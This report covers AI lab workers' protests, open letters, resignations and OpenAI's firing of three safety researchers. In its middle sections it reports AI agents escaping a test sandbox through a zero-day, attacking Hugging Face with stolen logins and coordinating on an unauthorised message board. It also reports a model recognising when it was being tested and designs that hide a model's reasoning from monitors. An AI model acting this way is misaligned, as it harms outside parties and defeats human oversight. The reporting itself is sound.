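| AI ethics | 7 | 5% |
| Climate | 2 | 1% |
| Everything else | 39 | 25% |

The study has no separate category for AI safety. A protest about safety would presumably fall under AI ethics, so at most one action in twenty was about safety, and probably fewer. However, newspapers choose which disputes to cover, and they have fewer ways to learn about an argument over test results than about a crowd outside an office. The study also left out Amazon, where climate protests seem to be more common.

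Collective Action in Tech, a volunteer database of protests across the industry, recorded 506 actions before it ended. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Collective Action in Tech Archive* (2022) lists the project as "put to rest". In an early count from the database, 36% of the actions by full-time office staff concerned matters outside their own jobs, such as climate change or government contracts, while 18% concerned working conditions and 16% discrimination. Manual and contract workers organised mostly over pay and benefits (53%). Highly paid staff were therefore willing to act on behalf of other people, at least for a time. Progressive International (2021) found in the same database that protests by office staff fell sharply in 2020, while those by gig, contract and manual workers kept growing.

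Protests over ethics and over pay are more closely linked than these counts suggest. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found that social activism at a technology company made activism over working conditions more likely there six months to a year later. They think campaigning together builds trust among workers, and management's reaction gives them a grievance of their own. At Google, the harassment walkout came about seven months after the Maven letter, and staff at Google DeepMind later tried to form a union partly because of military work. Even a failed safety campaign might prepare engineers for a later one.

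In an earlier version of the database, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found that 25 of more than 300 collective actions between 2010 and 2020, or about 8%, involved AI. Ten of the 25 opposed particular contracts, several others were about pay and conditions on Mechanical Turk, and a few followed Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. They chose to focus on harm from systems that work as intended, so their study applies better to a dispute over drones than to one over a model that behaves unpredictably.

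They also sorted the protesters' arguments by the kind of authority workers claimed. Some workers said an AI system was harming them personally, as delivery drivers did when an app sent them the wrong way down one-way streets. Others said they should have a say in how people use a product because they had built it. The rest claimed to know the system better than the managers who made decisions about it.

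Ruth's warning about her lab's model would rest on what she knows from testing it. Such arguments were rare among engineers at big companies. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan classify seven protests at Google and Microsoft in 2018 and 2019, including those over Maven, the air gap and the army headsets, as being about control over the product of one's labour. Their example of an argument from knowledge dates from 1986, when 14 employees of the telephone company AT&T and 30 outside computer scientists wrote to President Reagan with much the same objection to his missile shield as Parnas had raised.

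The Google employees who signed the April 2026 letter combined the two arguments. SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter urging CEO to reject US military* (2026) quotes them as saying that, as people who work on AI, they know these systems "do make mistakes", and that their closeness to the technology gives them a responsibility to prevent its most dangerous uses. Engineers could make the same argument about a release with no military customer.

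## Do the safety letters signed by AI lab staff oppose their employers?

AI lab employees have also signed letters about AI development in general, rather than about a particular customer. In November 2023 nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. In September 2024 more than 100 current and former lab staff supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models. In July 2026 more than 1,000 people signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for ways to slow the automation of AI research.

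| | OpenAI letter, November 2023 | SB 1047 letter, September 2024 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The directors resign and Altman returns | The governor signs the bill | The government supports an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development |
| Addressee | OpenAI's board | Gavin Newsom, governor of California | US government |
| Signatories | 745 of 770 employees, including most top managers | Over 100 current and former staff of five labs | 1,224 people by 29 July, from a chief executive to junior staff |
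| Employer's position | Directors against, managers in favour | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic mildly in favour; xAI's owner in favour | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour; Google noncommittal; Meta silent |
| Cost of signing | Low, since Microsoft had promised everyone a job | Substantial for current staff of the labs that opposed the bill | Low at OpenAI and Anthropic, less clear elsewhere |
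| What followed | Altman returned within five days | Newsom vetoed the bill | Some labs delayed training; the government preferred voluntary arrangements |

### The revolt against OpenAI's board

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. The board could dismiss the chief executive, which made it an unusually strong form of internal safety oversight.

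On 17 November the directors used this power, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. According to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a critical history of the company on a personal blog, reporters later learned that the directors thought he had withheld information about the launch of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had misinformed them about the company's few formal safety processes. The directors gave the staff almost none of these reasons at the time.

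The signers replied that the directors were not competent to oversee OpenAI and had never provided any written evidence. They wanted every director to resign, new independent directors to join, and Altman and Greg Brockman to return. Otherwise, they wrote, they might leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary that the two men were going to run. The signers included Mira Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive and then replaced, and Ilya Sutskever, who as a director had helped remove Altman three days earlier. Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman soon left the board.

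It is hard to say whether the signers were opposing their employer, because the directors were legally in charge of OpenAI but the managers who set the staff's work and pay sided with the signers. A planned share sale also valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and staff who hoped to sell vested equity stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. Some employees later told reporters that colleagues had pressed them to sign, and with only 25 names missing from the letter, anyone who refused would have been easy to notice.

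BART's directors refused to check the managers when three engineers wanted them to, whereas OpenAI's directors tried to check Altman and the staff forced them to back down. This does not establish that the staff disliked oversight. They had seen no evidence against Altman, and people who want a strong board can still object to directors who nearly destroy a company without explaining why. A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety.

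The episode is much better evidence of AI engineers' power than of what they want. They had another place to work and threatened to move there together, and no other group of AI engineers has won so much so quickly.

### The letter for SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A company developing one would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. California's attorney general could have sued a company whose model caused a catastrophe.

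In the letter, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI told Newsom that the most powerful models might soon help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They thought companies could test for such dangers and guard against them.

OpenAI had publicly opposed the bill a few weeks earlier, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. Google and Meta opposed it too. An OpenAI engineer who signed was therefore contradicting her employer about a law that would bind it. An Anthropic engineer risked much less, since Anthropic had told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill outright.

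Former employees, such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, no longer had a job to lose. Their contracts could still restrain them, as 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had complained in June 2024, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

The signers who still worked at OpenAI, Google or Meta are the clearest evidence in the three letters that some AI engineers support safety oversight against their employer's wishes. But there cannot have been many of them, because the letter had just over 100 signatures from current and former staff of five labs that employed thousands of people.

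The signers also had little to bargain with, since they gave Newsom an expert opinion and did not threaten to stop work if he ignored it. He vetoed the bill on 29 September, less than three weeks after receiving the letter, and objected that the bill's rules depended on a model's size and not on how people used it. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

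### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The Indian Express reports that the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped their sandbox to get material from the cybersecurity exam they were taking. They got out through a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw unknown to its maker. Once on the internet, they used a series of login details to attack Hugging Face, and they also targeted Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* describes the login details as stolen.

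The route resembled the one Ruth traced out of her own lab's sandbox, and OpenAI's agents were also trying to do well at a task. METR, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in to investigate, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the exam was scored.

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, and two days later The Information (2026) reported that the hack had spooked OpenAI's employees. The public then knew only a mild version of what had happened. On 28 July, Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* described two test models that had escaped. METR did not report until late August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in and coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

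### The request to pace the frontier

The pacing letter came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The incident may well have persuaded people to sign, but the letter does not mention it and is mainly about the automation of AI research. If AI systems do more of the work of improving AI, each improvement can speed up the next, and progress may accelerate until nobody understands or controls the results.

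The signers argued that society may then need more time. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world has no way to slow everyone down together. The signers therefore asked the American government to support international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

They did not describe these tools. One possible example is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November on how its models' perplexity had improved over time and proposed using the measure to pace AI development. Companies or governments could agree on how fast perplexity may fall, but someone would have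 to check that every company measured it the same way and reported it truthfully.

Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that nobody who signed was asking for a pause or slowdown at the time. Some coverage suggested otherwise. Gold's report, for example, began by saying that staff were urging the government to slow AI development.

The number of signatures rose quickly:

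- On the afternoon of 28 July it was over 1,100, from nearly a dozen companies, according to Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.
- Late that evening Stan put it at 1,134.
- On 29 July the letter's own website showed 1,171.
- Later figures went higher still. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, gave 1,224 the day after the letter appeared.

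Like "We Will Not Be Divided" five months earlier, the letter had signers from more than one company, but this time they were far more senior. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed with several of his co-founders. OpenAI's signers included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Meta's chief scientist signed too. thezvi noticed that xAI, which by then belonged to SpaceX, was the only major lab missing.

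Anthropic announced it supported the petition. OpenAI said AI development might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the American government. Google told Metz and Ghaffary only that it was committed to developing AI safely. Meta declined to comment to Gold.

An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with her chief executive, so her signature is almost no evidence of independence. People at Google and Meta had less reassurance, though they could see that some of their own executives had signed. Timing could also matter, because someone who signed before the companies announced their support might have expected trouble. More than nine in ten of the 1,224 signatories had signed by late on 28 July. But most of them probably signed while the letter was circulating privately, and outsiders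 cannot tell which of them already knew their bosses were signing.

### How much of OpenAI signed

On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask searched the list of signatures for each company's name and divided the counts by the number of employees shown on LinkedIn. He found 546 signers at Anthropic (9.8% of employees), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and Google DeepMind (1.9%), as quoted by thezvi.

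A later count of OpenAI signers, 394, comes from *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers around the start of October. The company said it did so because they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Neither side gave the pacing letter as a reason for the dismissals.

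OpenAI's headcount in July is harder to find. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*, which relays a Financial Times report from March, gives 4,500 employees at that time and a plan to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. Steady hiring would have brought the total to about 6,100 by late July. LinkedIn showed 10,473, which is more than the year-end target. OpenAI may have hired faster than planned, but LinkedIn's figure is also self-reported, so it can include contractors and former employees.

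| Assumed number of OpenAI staff | Share represented by 394 signers |
|---|---|
| 4,500 (reported in March) | 8.8% |
| 6,100 (steady hiring until late July) | 6.5% |
| 8,000 (planned for December) | 4.9% |
| 10,473 (LinkedIn, 28 July) | 3.8% |

The best single estimate is probably 6% or 7%, but anything from 4% to 9% is possible. In November 2023 the share was 97%.

The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI's staff had become far less willing to speak up. In 2023 the staff faced an emergency that threatened everybody's job and shares, and their colleagues sought signatures across a small company. Nobody's job depended on the pacing letter, and thezvi thought the organisers had focused on senior people. Many employees may never have been asked to sign. Those who ignored the letter did not stand out, since at least nine in ten of their colleagues had not signed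 either.

The workforce had also changed. Even if all 770 people from 2023 had stayed, more than four in five of the 4,500 employees in March 2026 would have joined since. Many newcomers were not AI engineers, and OpenAI planned to put some new recruits into sales. If half of the staff in July were AI engineers and all the signers were among them, about 13% of OpenAI's AI engineers signed.

Some of OpenAI's leaders were in both groups of signers. Mark Chen and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba were among the first to sign in 2023 and signed again in 2026. Pachocki resigned in 2023 on the day the board dismissed Altman, and returned when Altman did. It would be odd to call these men opponents of their employer, since they helped run it on both occasions.

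### Did the signers move their companies?

Anthropic and OpenAI might have supported the letter because so many of their employees had signed it. Or the signers might have asked for something that both companies already accepted, in which case the companies gave up nothing by supporting it.

The companies' earlier statements favour the second explanation. According to Metz and Ghaffary, Anthropic had said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow down or temporarily pause. Altman and Demis Hassabis had recently called for a new international body to vet the most advanced models. Gold adds that Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had endorsed Hassabis's version. On the day of the letter, Altman also said in a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

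The companies also had commercial reasons to like the request. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to rivals that do not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a three-month delay would cost a lab $3 billion if its rivals carried on and almost nothing if they all stopped. The lab could support a rule that applied to everyone, even though it would fight one that applied to it alone. Competition law may also forbid labs from agreeing among themselves to slow down. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) wrote *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* for labs worried about this. A government that organised the slowdown could solve both the commercial and the legal problem.

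The labs did more after July than before. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in August. Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September and went further on 30 November. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he said Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and he wanted the government to have the power to halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily. He also asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. Unlike the pacing letter, these are specific, binding forms of safety oversight.

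But other causes explain most of this at least as well. Rodriguez attributes OpenAI's pause to the discovery that Astra, its new model, was extremely good at hacking. By late November, the Democrats had won sweeping victories in the midterm elections and the public was more worried about AI, so safety laws were more likely whatever the staff thought. And Amodei had signed the letter himself, so his later proposals are weak evidence that employees pushed a reluctant employer.

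The letter may still have had some influence. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. An engineer at OpenAI may want a coordinated slowdown but say nothing because she assumes that Google's engineers would ignore it, while they assume the same about her. A public list of names corrects both assumptions. An executive who signed would also find it slightly more embarrassing to oppose pacing later.

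Staff may also have influenced their managers before the letter existed. Korbak and colleagues say that Jasmine Wang, one of the three dismissed researchers, coined the term "pacing". If her managers came to agree with her over months of ordinary conversation, executives and staff would have signed the same document without visible conflict, as they did in July. This kind of influence leaves almost no trace, so a lack of conflict is only weak evidence of deference.

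The signers were addressing the American government, which did not make pacing compulsory. *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, reports that President Trump signed orders to limit state regulation. He also chose a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies examine new models before release.

### Too weak, or too useful to the large labs?

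Some people think AI is too dangerous for a request this modest. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades, told TVW that building superintelligence with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". He was not discussing the letter, but anyone who agrees with him should want governments to stop the work now and will see little use in an option to slow it later.

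Several signers also wanted to go further than what they had signed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Schulman wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Both comments are much milder than Jacob Coxon's warning when he resigned from Anthropic that September.

thezvi, who would have said more about the danger of extinction, nevertheless called the letter masterfully worded. Because it asked only for preparation, people could sign it without agreeing that the danger was already serious enough to act. He is probably right that a blunter text would have attracted fewer names. In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. Gao signed that too, but very few other current lab employees did.

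But wording that attracts signatures also makes them less informative. The pacing letter required nothing of any lab, so an engineer could sign it and then help release an inadequately tested model without contradicting herself. Five weeks later, OpenAI faced a similar choice over Astra. According to Rodriguez, outside testers said they could not tell whether the model was safe, partly because it could recognise about half the time that it was being tested. OpenAI released it anyway. A letter asking the company to wait would have been a much harder test of whether its staff would oppose it, but no such letter with hundreds of OpenAI names became public.

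TVW reports that other critics expect talk of an AI doomsday to lead to regulation that favours technology giants over smaller competitors. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has called "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger. Both objections apply to the pacing letter, though neither was aimed specifically at it, because governments might give the leading labs a large part in designing the tools.

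Some evidence supports this suspicion. On the day the letter appeared, The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had quietly joined forces in Washington "in the interest of self-preservation", just as the Trump administration was finishing its rules for the most advanced models. The Business Times reports that both companies later backed three bills to tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which would hinder their Chinese competitors. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on the day Amodei called for a power to halt development, but they were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of his proposals.

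On the other hand, some signers work for companies that a cartel of large labs would want to keep out. The Indian Express lists employees of Thinking Machines and the French developer Mistral among the signers. They may simply have been worried about the danger, but they could also expect to gain from some kinds of pacing. A limit on only the most advanced models would give smaller companies time to catch up, but an expensive licence for every developer would shut many of them out. The signers did not commit to either policy.

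## What happens to AI engineers who resign or speak out?

Engineers who resign publicly or take a complaint outside the usual channels have to act more or less alone, which makes them easier for an employer to punish than a thousand people who sign the same letter.

### Timnit Gebru and Google, 2020

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They argued that these models used a great deal of energy, absorbed prejudice from the web, and produced fluent text that could mislead people. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Gebru emailed her managers to ask who had reviewed the paper and how, and said that if they didn't tell her, she would agree a date to leave. She also complained to an internal mailing list that Google's diversity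 programmes achieved nothing.

In early December Google replied to Gebru that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. She said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work and had reached the reviewers too late. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest letter. Sundar Pichai apologised for the distrust Gebru's departure had caused, but Google did not take her back. In February 2021 it dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, whom it accused of copying confidential files. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

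The paper came out a month later and became one of the best known in the field, and Gebru founded a research institute. She had wanted to know who inside Google could block a paper and why, which was a demand for fairer internal review. Google revised its procedure for reviewing papers, but nobody outside the company gained any power over its AI work as a result.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Jan Leike at OpenAI, 2024

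In April 2024 OpenAI reportedly fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, after an internal inquiry into leaks. It was unclear what they had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI much more capable than themselves.

In a podcast that June, he said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its technology, and had sent it to some of the directors after a serious security incident. He said he received an official warning for this, and that the company later told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. The company's formal reason was that he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers, after removing what he thought was confidential. OpenAI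 denied that his security complaint led to his dismissal.

Later events support the complaint, though not necessarily his account of the dismissal. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people who knew of such warnings, some made before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Some employees who raised the problem concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working.

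Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and explained why on X. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised his team 20% of its computing power, but Leike said the team was struggling to get enough. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. That same week, OpenAI closed the team and moved its work into other research groups. Before the end of the month, Leike was doing similar research at Anthropic.

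Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left OpenAI, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he gave up equity to stay free to criticise the company. It also reported that four of them, including Kokotajlo, Leike and Aschenbrenner, did not seem to have signed the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. Only about 25 employees had not signed, so OpenAI lost roughly a sixth of them within six months. The numbers are tiny, but the departures are what Hirschman would expect where leaving is easy.

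### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, posted a resignation letter on X on 9 February 2026. He warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not specify why he was leaving (Entrepreneur, *Researchers Leave OpenAI, Anthropic With Dire Warnings*, 2026). Because he named no decision that he objected to, Anthropic had nothing specific to answer, and a regulator would have had nothing to investigate.

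Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week in an essay for The New York Times. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, she warned that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and careers, and that an advertising business built on this "archive of human candor" could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understood. OpenAI did not respond to the outlet's request for comment and continued testing adverts. Hitzig was much more specific than Sharma. She also asked for oversight, though of advertising rather than dangerous models, suggesting that if OpenAI had to carry adverts, an independent body should have binding power over how it used personal data.

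Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had far more effect. He told The Wall Street Journal, in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shocked him. Days after METR's report appeared, he warned on X that AI could kill everyone. He reportedly left before his equity vested. Within about a week, Amodei and Altman had both called for slower development.

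Politicians paid attention too. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi reports that Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had arranged to see one member of Congress, and about six came with urgent questions. The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in a week as in the whole previous year, although it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

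Sharma had held a more senior post than Coxon and had also warned of peril seven months earlier, but with no comparable result. Coxon stated his fears more plainly, but he also spoke just after the public learned that hundreds of AI agents had attacked a company. His resignation probably wouldn't have had the same effect in February.

Some people inside the labs openly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger did so while working at Anthropic, which suggests that an employee there could say such things and keep the job, at least for a time. But thezvi observes that most of those who talk publicly about extinction are former staff. He attributes this mainly to cultural pressure on current employees and sometimes to a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic.

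Robert O'Callahan followed Coxon by resigning from Google, where his DeepMind team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper. He said he had enjoyed the work and loved his colleagues, but thought AI was already progressing too fast.

In 2026, Sofia Liguori of Google DeepMind published her lifetime non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids criticism of the employer. Outsiders can't distinguish an engineer who accepts such a clause and leaves quietly from one who has no complaints, so silence after a departure is weak evidence of why the engineer left.

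### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in autumn 2026 is the most important of these cases because the three had been asking for outside checks on their employer's work. The case began with a technical dispute. Since late 2024, many AI models have written out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read this "chain of thought" to find out what a model is planning. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that AI companies should preserve researchers' ability to do this, and Wang was a co-author.

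By the summer of 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing designs that would let models reason longer while writing down less. The Wall Street Journal reconstructed what followed.

1. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.
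2. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He said that he discussed it with a director and a senior executive, and that he shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt after OpenAI authorised him to talk to him.
3. Meanwhile OpenAI made Korbak its technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the records. Korbak complained internally that METR would not get enough access, while a vice-president, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property.
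4. On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report confused. Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source.
5. Security staff called in several employees, including the three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete messages automatically.
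6. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October, and OpenAI replied the next day. The Indian Express (2026) printed OpenAI's statement in full, and Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* summarised the letter. The table also draws on what both sides told The Wall Street Journal or wrote on X, and on *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report published by KJZZ.

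| Subject | The three researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Balesni: they put safety before the company's short-term interests | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once |
| Contact with outsiders | Within their mandate, and discussed with directors and top executives | Nobody had approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason |
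| What they are supposed to have revealed | Nothing confidential; they were not the source for The Information | A "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter covers, with no details |
| Effect on colleagues | Staff are now afraid to speak | Staff argue about safety every day, and nobody loses a job for raising concerns |
| What OpenAI should do next | Bring in outside auditors as promised, keep models' reasoning readable, support open discussion with outside researchers | Agrees |

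Both sides agree that an investigation preceded the dismissals, that Korbak and Balesni used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, and that Wang opened an email meant for an executive. Wang says she opened it by mistake and reported it at once, and that she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access to that inbox. She also says OpenAI told her she was being dismissed for repeatedly accessing the executive's email. But a spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang is accused of doing wrong.

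No outsider can check what information the three passed on, whether Balesni's permission to talk to Greenblatt covered everything he told him, or what the further breach of trust was. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. The deleted messages might have settled part of the argument, in either side's favour. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, which is a fair defence, but without them he can't prove what he wrote.

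All three were prominent advocates of readable reasoning and outside audits, which makes the firings look suspicious. But the leak concerned that subject, so an honest investigator would also have started with the people who worked on it and talked to outsiders about it. OpenAI had also tolerated a good deal of public criticism before the firings, which makes it less likely that the company simply wanted to silence critics. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had written, while an employee, that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans.

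In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin finds it telling that the three researchers were dismissed at the same moment but reported different and weak reasons. He thinks the reasons were probably pretexts, which left the real motive unclear. thezvi concedes that OpenAI might have legal or ethical grounds for withholding a good explanation. Most of the outsiders whose comments he collected believed the researchers, largely because of how OpenAI had treated people like Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner said he had removed confidential details from a document before sharing it.

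A company hiding retaliation and a company protecting a secret would both refuse to give details, so a refusal is weak evidence for either. How OpenAI treated the other employees whom its investigators questioned would be more informative. If some who had never criticised the company had also used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, the case for retaliation would be much stronger.

OpenAI's secrecy about the design of its models also has an ordinary commercial explanation, and other companies have the same motive. Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff access much like that of its own employees, but told employees not to discuss model architectures because it feared leaks. But a model's architecture may determine whether anyone can read its reasoning, so an engineer may be unable to warn about unreadable reasoning without revealing a trade secret.

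Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. thezvi noticed that current OpenAI employees had not commented on the case. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations.

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the case. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They also raised an earlier warning, first reported by The New York Times. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees had gone directly to executives, as a company would presumably prefer, and told them that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly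 during tests. The warning made no difference, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to abandon outside audits altogether, but on 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Still, thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise to match Anthropic, which had pledged access like an employee's. The projects are short pilots, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal chats, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. One of the four, Apollo Research, may not publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. So an engineer can warn Apollo, but OpenAI will often have a say in whether the public hears about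 it. All three dismissed researchers called the arrangement a retreat.

### How often employers retaliate

The standard study of retaliation is *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* (1999), in which the sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe compared American employees who reported wrongdoing at work with others who saw it and kept quiet. Of those who reported it, 69% said they lost their job or had to retire as a result, and 64% said employers blacklisted them in their field. Retaliation was most severe when the wrongdoing was part of how the organisation made its money. Neither the way people disclosed the wrongdoing nor their personal characteristics protected them.

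These figures are probably too high for complaints in general, because Rothschild and Miethe found many of their whistleblowers through organisations that help people in trouble. A 2013 survey of American workers by the Ethics Resource Center, a non-profit, found that 21% of those who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation. Most of them had simply told a manager. Neither study covered AI labs, and much of what worries AI engineers isn't misconduct in the legal sense. But releasing models is central to how a lab makes money, so an engineer who tries to stop a release is in the situation that Rothschild and Miethe found most dangerous.

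News reports can't be used to estimate how often engineers who object are dismissed, because journalists are far more likely to hear about a dismissal than about a complaint that a manager quietly dealt with. Suppose, hypothetically, that 200 engineers raise safety objections in one year and 10 of them lose their jobs. Newspapers report 6 of the dismissals and 2 of the other 190 complaints. A reader who saw only those 8 cases might put the risk of dismissal at 75%, when it is 5%.

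Much retaliation also goes unreported. A manager can give an engineer duller work, as Thiokol did when it shut Boisjoly out of important projects, or a smaller bonus, and nobody will write about it. People who sign a non-disparagement clause can't easily correct the record. The engineers whose names are known tend to be those other employers want, such as Leike, who moved to Anthropic. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that attracted more than $1.5 billion. A contractor who lost work after complaining would probably never appear in a newspaper.

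### Quitting or staying

People who agree that AI may be catastrophic disagree sharply about whether to work at a lab. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander named one position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". On this view, worried employees should quit whatever their role, even if they think their company is better than its competitors and expect the others to carry on. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, by thezvi, summarises and attacks Alexander's case against SURA.

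Alexander supports a worldwide pause but thinks it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, people will have to rely largely on the labs' safety work, and the labs will do it better if they employ people who take the danger seriously. Asking those people to quit makes a pause more likely but makes things worse if there is no pause. Whether this is a good trade depends mostly on how likely a pause is and how much the labs' safety work can achieve without one.

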